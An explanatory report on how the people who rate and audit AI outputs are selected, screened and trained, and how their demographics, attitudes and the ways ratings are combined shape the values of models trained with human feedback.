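# How the people who review AI outputs are selected and trained, and how this affects the values they apply

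## Who reviews AI outputs, and what their judgments decide

Many people now judge the output of AI systems for a living. Some work for the companies that build the systems, usually through a contractor. Others work for the hospitals, banks and public offices that use them. They rank answers, mark harmful ones, grade the AI's work in their own profession, and approve or overturn its decisions. Employers use many names for the job, including rater, labeler, annotator, grader and AI trainer. This report uses "reviewer" for all of them.

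The workforce is large, though nobody seems to have a good count. Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, claims more than 900,000 registered "experts" in 52 countries, according to La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA*, but not all of them are necessarily working. In *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, the sociologist Antonio Casilli quotes The Guardian's finding that thousands of contract workers rate and moderate the output of Google's chatbot Gemini and its search summaries.

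### Raters, auditors and overseers

Most reviewers produce ratings that train or test a model. For instance, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports that hundreds of contractors on OpenAI's Project Lily rate ChatGPT's replies to real users. A single rating decides very little, whether it is used for training or testing. Each training rating is one of many thousands and slightly changes how the model answers everyone afterwards, while test ratings go into a score that developers use to compare versions of the model.

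A smaller group of auditors checks the reviewers' work. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes contractors who check other contractors' work on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. One of their tasks is to catch colleagues who use a chatbot to do the work. Digital Today reports that on another OpenAI project, the contracting firm Handshake AI checks each contribution twice, once with an expert from the relevant industry. A reviewer may lose the work because of an auditor's verdict, and the verdict also teaches everyone else on the project what counts as a good rating. Auditors are therefore one of the main ways an organisation passes its own standard on to reviewers.

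Overseers have the authority to accept, change or reject an AI system's decision before it takes effect, and the law sets some of their duties. They include radiologists who read a scan after software has analysed it and benefits officers who must sign off a suggested refusal. Their decisions need not change any model, but they immediately affect an individual patient or applicant. An overseer with unusual views still decides the case, whereas hundreds of colleagues will outvote a rater with the same views.

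### From a rating to a changed model

Developers need ratings because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. But people can tell a better answer from a worse one, and they find this much easier than writing a good answer themselves. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the training method of that name, treats ratings as a substitute for the missing formula.

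Outlier tells its reviewers to read a conversation, compare two models' answers to the same request, pick the better one and explain the choice, according to instructions quoted in La Nación. A Spanish mathematician who works there told the newspaper that he often writes the request himself, on a topic the project sets, and that at least one of the two answers has to contain an error. He scores each answer on the project's criteria (whether it follows the instructions, is correct, and has the right tone and layout) before he picks the better one.

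Reviewers often mark their preference on a five- or eight-point scale, running from "A is much better" to "B is much better". The eight-point scale does not allow a tie. Lambert notes that developers who used it still reduced each rating to a binary signal for training, so slight and strong preferences counted the same. The preferred answer also only has to be better than the other one, and both may be wrong.

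To develop InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, whom it chose with a screening test (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The contractors wrote model answers, and OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. They also ranked sets of four to nine outputs, which gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per set. The researchers used rankings for some 33,000 requests to train a second model, called a reward model, which takes a request and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how well reviewers would like the answer.

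One formula ties these numbers to the ratings:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers. This is called the Bradley–Terry model, and it is still in use. *RLBFF* (2025), a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, trains such a model on human preference data. Equal scores give a probability of one half. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, rA − rB, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. Training adjusts the scores until the formula's predictions fit the ratings as closely as possible. For a single pair of answers that many reviewers have compared, the fit is best when the predicted share choosing A equals the actual share, p, which makes the gap ln(p/(1 − p)).

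Suppose 70% of reviewers prefer answer A to answer B. The fitted gap between A's score and B's is then ln(0.7/0.3), or about +0.85. If only 40% of a different pool prefer A, the gap between the same two answers becomes about −0.41, and a model trained on these scores moves towards B. If the two pools are combined in equal numbers, 55% prefer A and the gap is about +0.20. A scores higher, and the second pool's majority for B only narrows the margin.

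Random errors mostly weaken the signal, while a different mix of reviewers can reverse it. Cox spoke to a contractor who said they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. If a fifth of the 70% pool chose at random, A's share would drop to 66% and the gap to +0.66, which would still favor A, but less strongly. Deliberate sabotage does more harm, but over half of that pool would have to reverse their choices before the gap changed sign. Errors that consistently favor one kind of answer are an exception. Lambert warns that preference data can carry a bias toward long answers, flattery, or answers that open well, and a bias that reviewers share has the same effect as a shared value.

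The last step changes the language model itself. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal solution to this trade-off multiplies the odds of writing A rather than B by exp((rA − rB)/β). With β = 0.1, chosen only for illustration, a model that began by writing A and B equally often would end up writing A about 88% of the time given the mixed pool's 55% majority. With the 70% pool, it would almost never write B. Real training doesn't reach the ideal solution, but it still amplifies a majority rather than reproducing the split.

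Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their method aligns the model with the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers, and not with broader human values. To test how well those preferences carry over to other people, they divided the reviewers into five groups, trained reward models on four, and predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, slightly below the 72.4% for reviewers whose ratings the models had trained on. But all the reviewers were hired through the same channels, so the test provides little evidence about the preferences of people who would never have come through them.

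### How much reviewers agree

Organisations routinely check how often reviewers give the same verdict. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two reviewers agree.

Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 answers and flag the harmful ones. Both flag the same 10, both pass the same 80, and each flags 5 that the other passes, so their raw agreement is 90%. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, because each reviewer flagged only 15 answers. Two people who each flagged 15 at random would be expected to agree on 74.5% of the answers (0.15 × 0.15 for both flagging plus 0.85 × 0.85 for both passing). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been. Here it is (0.90 − 0.745)/(1 − 0.745), or about 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Agreement is lower still among the 20 answers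 that at least one reviewer flagged, since both reviewers flagged only half of them.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement among any number of reviewers, even when some ratings are missing. It can also count two ratings that are close on a scale as a smaller disagreement than two that are far apart.

In practice, agreement on preference ratings is modest. The contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered quite high given the difficulty of the task. Researchers on an earlier summarization project agreed 73% of the time. If the two answers in each comparison are equally likely to win, people choosing at random would agree half the time, and the contractors' agreement corrected for chance is roughly 0.45. Disagreement is therefore normal in this data, even among people who passed the same test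 and read the same instructions.

High agreement between reviewers is also weaker evidence of good reviewing than it seems, because two reviewers can miss the same mistake or share a view that few users hold. Low agreement can come from either poor work or a difference in outlook.

### Skill errors and value differences

A skill error is a judgment that the reviewer would withdraw if she learned the facts or read more carefully. For example, a reviewer might prefer a chatbot's answer because its layout is neat, without noticing that it adds up an invoice wrongly. She would change her mind if she saw the correct sum.

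A value difference is a disagreement that remains even when both reviewers know the facts and understand the question. For example, a man might ask for help with a eulogy for his father, whom he hadn't spoken to in years. Two reviewers compare two drafts, only one of which mentions the estrangement. The reviewer who puts candour first might prefer that draft, while the reviewer who puts the family's feelings first might prefer the other. There may be no further fact that would lead them to agree.

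A low rating for accurate but blunt medical advice is harder to classify. Suppose a patient asks about her chances with a late-stage cancer, and the answer opens with the correct survival rate and nothing to soften it. A reviewer might mark it down because she wrongly believes the figure is incorrect, which is a skill error. She might believe that patients who get the news this way stop reading and miss the advice on treatment. Research could in principle settle that factual claim, but she doesn't have the research in front of her. Or she might accept that this patient would cope well and still think a decent answer starts more kindly, which is a value difference.

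All of these lead to the same click on the screen, and the reward model learns from that click. The written explanation that Outlier asks for might distinguish between them if someone reads it.

The distinction between skill errors and value differences matters because the remedies differ. Better instruction, more time or a reviewer with medical training can remove skill errors. When the difference is one of values, correcting the reviewer until she matches the reference answers (the verdicts that the organisation treats as correct) replaces her values with the organisation's. That may be legitimate, since a company is entitled to decide how its product speaks to patients, but it doesn't correct a mistake. The agreement figures rise in both cases.

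### What AI graders do by 2026, and what people still do

Software now does the checks that need no opinion. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known result or, in Lambert's example, test whether every sentence of a poem about a goldfish begins with the letter g.

AI graders now also judge quality and tone. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), from NVIDIA, describes a "generative" reward model, a language model that reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, then scores each for helpfulness and ranks them. It compares every pair of answers that the model in training produces for a given request. The grader was itself trained on human preference ratings, votes from a public website where visitors compare chatbots, and some machine-made safety examples, a mix also described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). Human judgments therefore still influence the result indirectly,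 and each one affects many answers that no reviewer saw. NVIDIA also adds a preference of its own to those of the reviewers by giving a bonus to concise answers of good quality, partly to limit how much text the model generates.

Anthropic relies heavily on a written specification, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models. The company calls it the final authority on that subject. An AI grader can rank answers by how well they fit such a text, and those rankings can replace reviewers' ratings. The values then come mainly from whoever wrote the text and from how the grader interprets it.

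Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that crowd workers still carry out "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", which means trying to provoke bad behaviour. Automated audits and interviews supply much of the evidence about the models' conduct, but people still run some tests of chemical and biological risk. The company classed a test of political-style influence campaigns as inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people. Lambert writes that the exact balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

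He says human effort also goes into writing the requests on which models train and into tasks at the edge of what models can do. That fits the recruitment of professionals. Cardiologists on Outlier devise complicated heart cases, check AI-written reports and rank the AI's answers, according to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026).

Auditing is another job that companies want people to do without AI. Auditors on OpenAI projects may not use AI to review work or write feedback, according to an internal document that Cox obtained. The ban also covers translation tools and the grammar checker Grammarly. Mercor, a firm that supplies contractors for this work, told him that it removes anyone it catches using a language model, but one contractor said that colleagues do it "all the time". An unknown share of the ratings that developers buy as human judgment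 therefore already comes from another AI.

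## How reviewers' backgrounds affect their ratings and the models trained on them

A reviewer's background affects a finished model only if people with different backgrounds rate the same output differently, and the difference remains after developers combine everyone's ratings and train on them. People who differ in race or politics may still agree about most chatbot answers, and a real difference might be too small or too scattered to change a model.

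### Attitudes and the rating of offensive posts

Some earlier research concerns social media posts rather than chatbots. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five were anti-Black, five contained swear words, and five were ordinary posts in African American English. Participants also filled in questionnaires on seven attitudes, such as whether hate speech does harm and how much they value tradition.

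Participants' attitudes predicted their ratings of the anti-Black posts much better than their race did. People who scored higher on a questionnaire measuring racist beliefs (denial of racial inequality or resentment of minorities) found the posts less racist, with a correlation of −0.57, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. People who thought hate speech harmful gave higher ratings (0.53), and conservatives gave lower ones (−0.44). Black participants found the posts slightly more offensive than white participants did, at 3.85 against 3.59 out of 5. That gap is 0.30 standard deviations, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.15 if the groups were the same size. The two groups' ratings of racism did not differ significantly.

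Some of this is close to circular, because the questionnaire and the rating partly measure the same belief. Someone who doubts that racial inequality exists is unlikely to see racism in a post that asks why there is no white history month. Many of these participants probably understood the post but disagreed about what counts as racism, so carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause, and more careful reading wouldn't settle the disagreement.

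Conservatives were more lenient than liberals about some posts but stricter about others. They found swearing more offensive (0.17), as did people who value tradition (0.25). In a second study, with 173 participants and 571 posts, they also rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist. A pool of conservative reviewers would therefore let through more insults to Black people and remove more swearing and more posts in African American English.

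The second study was closer to ordinary industry practice, with six raters per post: two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants. Racist beliefs were again linked to lower toxicity ratings for anti-Black posts. Both studies asked for personal opinions and did not define toxicity, which left a lot of room for raters' attitudes to affect their ratings. Reviewers who apply a company's definition might differ less, though Sap and colleagues note that some datasets collected with detailed definitions are still biased against African American English.

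### Safety ratings of chatbot conversations

*DICES Dataset* (2023) extended this kind of work to chatbots. A deliberately mixed pool of raters judged a chatbot's final reply in conversations where people had tried to provoke it into saying something unsafe. According to *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that reuses the data, the larger part has 990 conversations and 173 raters, balanced by gender and between the United States and India, with about 72 responses to each question. The smaller part has 350 conversations, all rated by the same 104 Americans.

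*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) opens with a conversation in which a user writes "let's look for the lynching tree" and the chatbot replies, "Great! I will be here when you return!" Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called the reply unsafe, against 36% of the 25 White raters. Across the whole panel, 61 raters called it unsafe, 35 called it safe and eight were unsure. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how large the gap usually is.

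To measure the usual gap, they fitted what statisticians call a multilevel model:

rating = α + αi + γj + β1X1 + … + βkXk + ε

Here α is the overall level, αi is rater i's tendency to see danger, and γj reflects how unsafe conversation j looks to everyone. Each X is 1 if the rater belongs to a particular group and 0 otherwise, each β is the effect of belonging to that group, and ε is whatever remains. The model includes αi because each of the 104 people rated 350 conversations, and one person's ratings are not independent evidence about their group. Without αi, one very harsh rater could make a whole demographic group look harsh.

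With everything else held constant, neither race nor gender alone made a clear difference, but combinations of the two did. South Asian women were less likely than White raters to rate a conversation "safe", while East Asian women had about half the odds of White men of calling one unsafe. Comparing only women with men, or only Asian with White raters, could hide these opposite tendencies.

Several of the other findings are shaky. The paper's abstract describes Indigenous raters as particularly sensitive to harm, but there were only ten. According to the text, older generations gave fewer "safe" ratings, but according to a figure caption, they gave fewer "unsafe" ones. The largest differences were between batches of conversations, and these were greater for non-White raters than for White ones. But the last batch had different conversations and only American raters, while the earlier ones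 also used raters in India. "South Asian" could therefore include people in India in the earlier batches but only people in the United States in the last one.

The researchers also removed 31 raters as unreliable, using unusually frequent disagreement with other raters as one warning sign. They checked each case by hand before excluding anyone, but a filter like this can still remove people with unusual views along with careless ones, which would make the groups look more alike than they are.

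### Training a separate model on each group's ratings

Differences in reviewers' ratings don't by themselves show that a model trained on them would change. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* by training models on the ratings of one group at a time.

The participants were 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person rated five AI responses on five scales (toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness), which gave 27,375 ratings. The responses were to requests related to gender, such as "Why are Australian women so aggressive and stupid?" A model without safety filtering wrote them, sometimes under an instruction to answer as an empathetic person or as a believer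 in patriarchy, so the responses varied widely.

The headline differences are that men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. The regression tables show that these percentages are changes in odds, which makes the differences sound larger than they are. If 30% of women agree that a response is toxic, 18% lower odds mean that about 26% of comparable men agree. If half of White participants call a response emotionally aware, 44% higher odds mean that 59% of Black participants do.

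The abstract gives the conservative figure for emotional awareness as 27.9%, but in the body of the paper it is 27.1%, and 27.9% is the figure for sensitivity. The error is harmless, but the finding is one of the weaker ones. The tables contain 70 demographic coefficients, and three or four would pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance. Seven passed, and the conservative difference in emotional awareness had the highest p-value of the seven (0.01).

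Country made no significant difference on any scale, but that may only be because the United States and Germany are similar. The design also can't separate the effects of country and language, because the Germans read machine translations of what the Americans read in English.

For the training experiment, Ali and colleagues drew equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which does not use the separate reward model described earlier. DPO trains the model on pairs of answers in which people rated one answer higher than the other. It uses the same Bradley–Terry formula, but the score of an answer is β × ln(π/π₀), where π is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, π₀ is that probability before training, and β again sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Training makes the higher-rated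 answer more likely relative to the lower-rated one.

They repeated each comparison on seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and pooled the results. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the trained models' outputs on scales from 0 to 1.

| Groups compared | Difference in ratings | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Men against women | Odds of a higher toxicity rating 18% lower | Model trained on men's ratings 0.035 more toxic |
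| Conservatives against liberals | Odds of a higher emotional awareness rating 27% higher | Model trained on conservatives' ratings 0.049 less emotionally aware |
| Black against White participants | Odds of a higher emotional awareness rating 44% higher | Model trained on Black participants' ratings 0.046 less emotionally aware |

All three differences between models were small but statistically significant (3.4 to 5.0 percentage points, as rounded in the paper's introduction). In this experiment, they appeared only in the quality that reviewers had rated. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness from those trained on men's, and the models trained on ratings of emotional awareness did not differ significantly in toxicity.

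In each comparison, the model trained on the more lenient group's ratings scored worse. This makes sense for toxicity, because men objected to fewer responses and so gave the model fewer examples of what to avoid. The result for emotional awareness is harder to interpret. Black participants rated the responses as more emotionally aware than White participants did, but the model trained on Black participants' ratings scored lower. GPT-4o mini assigned these scores, and two human experts checked them on 50 responses, with 85% agreement. If Black participants had a different but equally good idea of emotional awareness, a model that learned it well could still have scored lower.

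There are other reasons to be cautious about the exact numbers. Each response had only about three raters. The 138 Black participants supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, which is very little training data, and the equally large White sample may not have covered the same responses. The models were small and had mostly had their safety training removed, so the ratings could change their behaviour more than a commercial product's. The subject was gender, on which women and men, or liberals and conservatives, probably differ more than they do about a recipe or a spreadsheet. The experiment is still good evidence that a group's average tendency can affect a model's behaviour, but it doesn't show much about how large the effect would be in a product like ChatGPT.

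### AI graders match some groups better than others

There is evidence for the doubt about GPT-4o mini. In *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024) had it label offensive or hateful text in five existing datasets and compared its labels with those of different groups of people. In all five, its labels correlated less with Black annotators' average labels than with White annotators', by 0.05 to 0.25. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, showed the same pattern. Part of the gap may be an artefact, because Black annotators were a small minority in most of the datasets and an average of few ratings is noisier. Judging offensiveness is also a different task from judging emotional awareness. Still, it would be risky to treat GPT-4o mini as a neutral standard for comparing Black and White raters.

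Only the race gap held in all five datasets. Both models matched women's labels better than men's in four of them and men's better in the fifth. Alipour and colleagues think earlier papers contradicted each other partly because they relied on single datasets.

Sap and colleagues had found something similar in Perspective, a widely used commercial tool that scores text for toxicity. Its scores for anti-Black posts correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of participants who held more racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of participants who held fewer (0.17). The difference was just short of statistical significance, and the researchers called the analysis a pilot.

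*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) studied cases where a model chooses a label that no human annotator chose. The researchers tested four small open models on four datasets of hateful, violent or otherwise unacceptable messages. In these cases, the larger models were more confident than the smaller ones. All four models diverged most from the same demographic groups, which the researchers suspect is due to the text the models were first trained on. They stress that their method measures mismatch and can't establish its cause.

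These models are older or smaller than the graders developers now use, which may do better or worse. A company that replaces reviewers with an AI grader has still chosen whose judgment to use, perhaps without knowing whose it is. Lai and colleagues suggest using their measure to send doubtful cases to the human moderators whom the model resembles least.

### What a group average says about one reviewer

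One can hardly predict how a reviewer will rate from her demographic profile. In Ali and colleagues' data, members of the same group disagreed a great deal about toxicity. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among White participants, 0.39 among liberals and 0.44 among Black participants. It was 0.38 among both women and men, which means that two women who rated the same response disagreed about 62% as much as they would have by chance.

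In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested the same point more rigorously. They combined five datasets of texts rated for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment, with about 147,000 ratings from 2,614 annotators. The safety ratings came from the smaller part of DICES. They trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict how a particular person would rate a text. One version was given only the text. Others were also given the person's age, gender, race and education, or an anonymous ID number, or both.

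When the model had been trained on other ratings by the same annotators, their demographic details improved its predictions a little, and their ID numbers improved them much more. Adding the details to the ID numbers barely helped further. When the test used annotators whose ratings were not in the training data, the details were practically useless. The small gain in the first case came mainly from annotators with a unique combination of attributes. If a dataset has only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her just as an ID number would.

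Alipour and colleagues reached a compatible result with a different method. They tried to predict when a model's label would match an individual's. Gender and ethnicity explained almost nothing (0.015 on a measure of fit where 0 means no explanation). Adding the difficulty of the text, the person's general sensitivity and how typical the person was of their group raised this to 0.213. Some of that rise was guaranteed because they calculated these factors from the same labels they were trying to match, so the 0.015 figure is more informative.

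This is consistent with the training experiment, because demographics that barely predict one person's rating can still shift a group's average. In the earlier example, 30% of women and 26% of men call a response toxic. The best guess for any individual is "not toxic", so knowing the person's gender never changes the guess. But a thousand women will supply 300 toxic ratings and a thousand men 260, and training uses those totals.

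Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, give this a precise form. Suppose reviewers have a taste for some feature of an answer, such as length or a certain kind of name at the end. Reviewer k prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r1 + θk·δ1 − r2 − θk·δ2)))

where r is the answer's quality, δ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and θk is the strength of that reviewer's taste. Split θk into the average over all reviewers, θ̄, and the reviewer's own deviation from it, εk. The trained model never learns who gave which rating. It can therefore take on the average taste but not the deviations, which no single model could reproduce for everybody at once.

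This is why a different mix of reviewers can reverse what a model learns, as in the earlier example of two pools. If 70% of reviewers have θ = 1 and the rest have θ = −1, the average is 0.4, and with the proportions reversed it is −0.4. The average also represents the group less well when a few people do much of the work, because someone who supplies a fifth of the ratings has roughly a fifth of the weight in the average.

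Ferrara and colleagues simulated 60 annotators who preferred answers signed with one kind of name over another. A model trained on their ratings used both kinds equally often at first, but ended up choosing the favored kind 96% of the time. Their correction, which estimates the annotators' preference separately and keeps it out of the model, removed 81 to 95% of that shift. With ratings from 227 real people who tended to favor longer answers, it removed about half of the added length.

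The correction requires someone to name the feature in advance and decide that it shouldn't count. Ferrara and colleagues prove that no one can make that decision from the ratings alone. If every reviewer likes longer answers, the data look the same whether longer answers are better or the reviewers share a bias.

### Group, attitude, experience or habit

A difference between two groups of reviewers can have several causes, and the studies so far separate them only partly. For example, a Black reviewer who marks the reply about the lynching tree as unsafe may believe that chatbots in general shouldn't joke along with racial violence. Her family's history may make the word impossible for her to read lightly. She may flag a lot of replies, whatever the topic. Or she may have understood what the user meant, while a colleague thought the tree was a landmark on a walk. In that last case the colleague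 has made a skill error, so group differences can include mistakes as well as differences in values, and the reviewers who make the mistakes may belong to the majority.

The strongest evidence is for the effect of reviewers' attitudes, though most of it comes from Sap and colleagues, whose questionnaires covered subjects close to those of the posts. Orlikowski and colleagues mention a parallel study by Jiang and others which also found attitudes related to the task more informative than demographics. Attitudes and demographics overlap, so an apparent effect of demographics can be an effect of attitudes. Ali and colleagues asked reviewers about their political orientation but didn't measure their attitudes to gender, which might well have explained more than either politics or sex.

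Lived experience is harder to measure, and it doesn't always affect ratings in the way one would expect. Homan and colleagues describe a study of 17,280 raters by Kumar and others. LGBTQ+ raters were more likely to call posts toxic, but people who had often seen others attacked online were less likely to, perhaps because they had grown used to it. Two people can take opposite lessons from the same kind of experience, and a form that records only race, age and gender won't capture either lesson.

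Personal habit is the most ordinary explanation and the easiest to mistake for one of the others. Some reviewers readily give top scores, while others never do. This hardly matters in a large pool, where harsh and lenient raters are spread across all groups, but it can matter a lot in a small one. OpenAI had about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, so a group that made up a tenth of them would have had four members, and one harsh rater's habit could have been mistaken for a view the group shared.

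What an employer should do depends on which explanation is right. If attitudes drive the ratings, a racially balanced team can still have lopsided attitudes. The results of Sap and colleagues suggest this, since race only weakly predicted the ratings while racist beliefs strongly predicted them. Demographic balance would still help where a group shares relevant knowledge or experience, as in the lynching case. It is a rough tool for anything else, and its main advantage is probably that employers can count race and gender more easily than they can ask job applicants about their racial attitudes.

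### Majority votes and averages

Combining ratings can erase the differences within even a well-balanced team. The usual method is a majority vote, which can also widen differences between groups. Suppose a company assigns three reviewers at random to the lynching reply and goes with the majority. If each reviewer had the White raters' 36% chance of rating it "unsafe", the panel would do so about 30% of the time. With the Black raters' 70%, it would do so about 78% of the time. The gap grows from 34 points between individuals to 49 points between panels.

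Majority voting tends to erase a view that is in the minority in every group. If 30% of reviewers object to an answer, they will be the majority in about 22% of panels of three and 10% of panels of nine. A company that assigns more reviewers to each item to improve quality therefore also makes the minority less likely to win.

Taking a majority vote removes every dissenting label before training starts. In the four datasets that Lai and colleagues used, such labels made up between 26% and 47% of all individual labels.

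Ali and colleagues tested five ways of handling disagreement between reviewers, using their toxicity ratings and the same seven models, and compared how far training reduced toxicity. Keeping every rating separate reduced it most, by 0.242, followed by averaging the ratings for each response (0.229), taking a majority vote (0.158) and picking one rating at random (0.146). Keeping only the responses on which all reviewers agreed reduced it least, by 0.039.

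The paper presents this as a 53% advantage for preserving disagreement over majority voting. Part of that advantage must come from the amount of data. Keeping every rating gave 5,475 training labels, while majority voting gave one label for each of 1,761 responses. The unanimous set was smaller still, since people disagreed about 85% of the responses. But averaging also gives one label per response, and it did nearly as well as keeping every rating, so the amount of data can't explain the whole advantage. If one person strongly agrees that a response is toxic and two people disagree, majority voting gives "disagree", while averaging gives "neutral", which preserves some of the first person's objection.

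Majority voting did little better in this experiment than picking a rating at random, probably because about three raters using a five-point scale will often all choose different points, and the researchers broke such ties at random. Voting might have done better with more raters or simpler choices.

With those reservations, how ratings are combined seems to matter at least as much as who gave them. Using all ratings instead of a majority vote changed toxicity by 0.084, more than twice the 0.035 difference between models trained on men's and women's ratings. The number of points on the scale had an effect similar in size to that of reviewers' gender. When Ali and colleagues collapsed the five-point scale to a yes or no, the reduction in toxicity fell from 0.242 to 0.198. This result is relevant to the practice Lambert describes of reducing graded preferences to a binary signal.

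The experiment found lower toxicity, but it didn't measure whether outvoted reviewers would have recognised their views in the models. Keeping all the ratings does preserve some of the minority's weight. If 70% of reviewers prefer one answer, training on every rating fits the modest gap in scores worked out earlier, whereas training only on the majority verdict treats the split as unanimous and pushes the scores much further apart. Both methods still produce a single model, which will mostly write what the 70% wanted on that question.

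## Screening tests that select for agreement

Developers mostly use screening tests to find people who understand the task and read carefully. But a screening test can also remove a minority view before any ratings are submitted, by keeping out the people who hold it. A majority vote can have the same effect after reviewers have submitted their ratings.

In a typical test, the developer's staff choose and judge some items, such as pairs of chatbot answers, and their verdicts become the reference answers. Candidates then judge the same items, and the developer admits those who match the reference answers often enough. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of research on training with human ratings, lists two standard criteria: agreement with experts and agreement with other reviewers. The experts are often the developer's own researchers.

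Neither criterion distinguishes mistakes from differences in values. A candidate loses a point for overlooking a wrong sum in an invoice, and also for preferring a candid eulogy when the researchers preferred a tactful one.

### How OpenAI chose the InstructGPT reviewers

InstructGPT dates from 2022, but few later projects have published as much about their selection. The requests that reviewers would see included sensitive ones, so Ouyang and colleagues looked for people who would notice such content. They scored candidates from Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork on four criteria:

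- Agreement on flagging sensitive speech. The researchers marked the texts in a set that could arouse strong negative feelings, for instance because they were toxic, sexual, violent, judgmental or political. They then checked how often each candidate agreed with them.
- Agreement on rankings. Candidates ranked several answers to the same request by overall quality, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own.
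- Quality of answers to sensitive requests. Candidates wrote answers to requests that needed some tact, and the researchers graded them from 1 to 7.
- Self-assessed ability to spot sensitive speech. Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable doing this.

The researchers used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on flagging and on rankings, and an average grade of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. They made the final choice subjectively, using anonymized data.

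For the fourth criterion, the researchers asked candidates which groups' sensitive content they could recognise. OpenAI wanted a team that could collectively do this for many different groups, but the researchers said they could not legally hire contractors by demographic criteria. The question was the only criterion aimed at variety, and it was a weak one, since a confident candidate will name more groups than a modest one. The other three, including the written answers that the researchers graded themselves, all favoured people whose judgment was close to the researchers'.

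Nineteen of the roughly 40 people hired answered a voluntary survey. About three-quarters were under 35 and nearly 90% had a degree. Half described themselves as Southeast Asian and just under a third as white. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each), followed by American (17%). The demographic questions covered only gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education, not attitudes, which seem to affect ratings of offensive posts more than demographics do. Ouyang and colleagues published no comparison with the candidates they rejected, so we can't tell from the survey whether the test favored people who shared the researchers' views.

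The researchers trace their influence on the model to the instructions they wrote and the questions they answered in a chat room. The screening test also gave them influence, because it affected who would read those instructions.

### Stricter and looser tests

OpenAI emphasized agreement because its reviewers had often disagreed with its researchers in an earlier project. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), reviewers picking the best of several summaries chose the same one as the researchers only 38% of the time. The model trained on their choices wrote summaries that the reviewers liked but the researchers thought were poor.

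In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's researchers defined a good summary as one that was good "according to our judgments". They hired reviewers because they didn't have time to make all the comparisons themselves. Reviewers first did paid training on a shared set of summaries, and stayed on only if they were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. On one subset of comparisons, the reviewers who stayed agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. On comparisons that hard, a researcher might fail a colleague's test if the cutoff were 75%.

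The same project provides some evidence against strict selection. Leaving out the ratings of reviewers with poorer agreement did not improve the reward model. But everyone in that comparison had already passed the entry threshold, so the result doesn't show what would have happened without one.

Anthropic screened reviewers more loosely for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) and did not filter them by agreement. Its researchers guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the AI would also judge its answers well. They invited American workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, looked closely at the 20 or so who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations were varied and sophisticated. They largely let reviewers decide what "helpful" and "harmful"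 meant.

These reviewers agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time, which the researchers considered poor. With the rough correction for chance used earlier, their agreement was about 0.26, compared with 0.54 for OpenAI's summarization reviewers. The tasks were different, so the screening tests can't explain the whole gap. Some of the disagreement was probably skill error, because reviewers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work.

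Judging people by their writing has its own bias, presumably toward the well educated. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what AI companies publish about this work, notes that more than 70% of Anthropic's reviewers had a degree.

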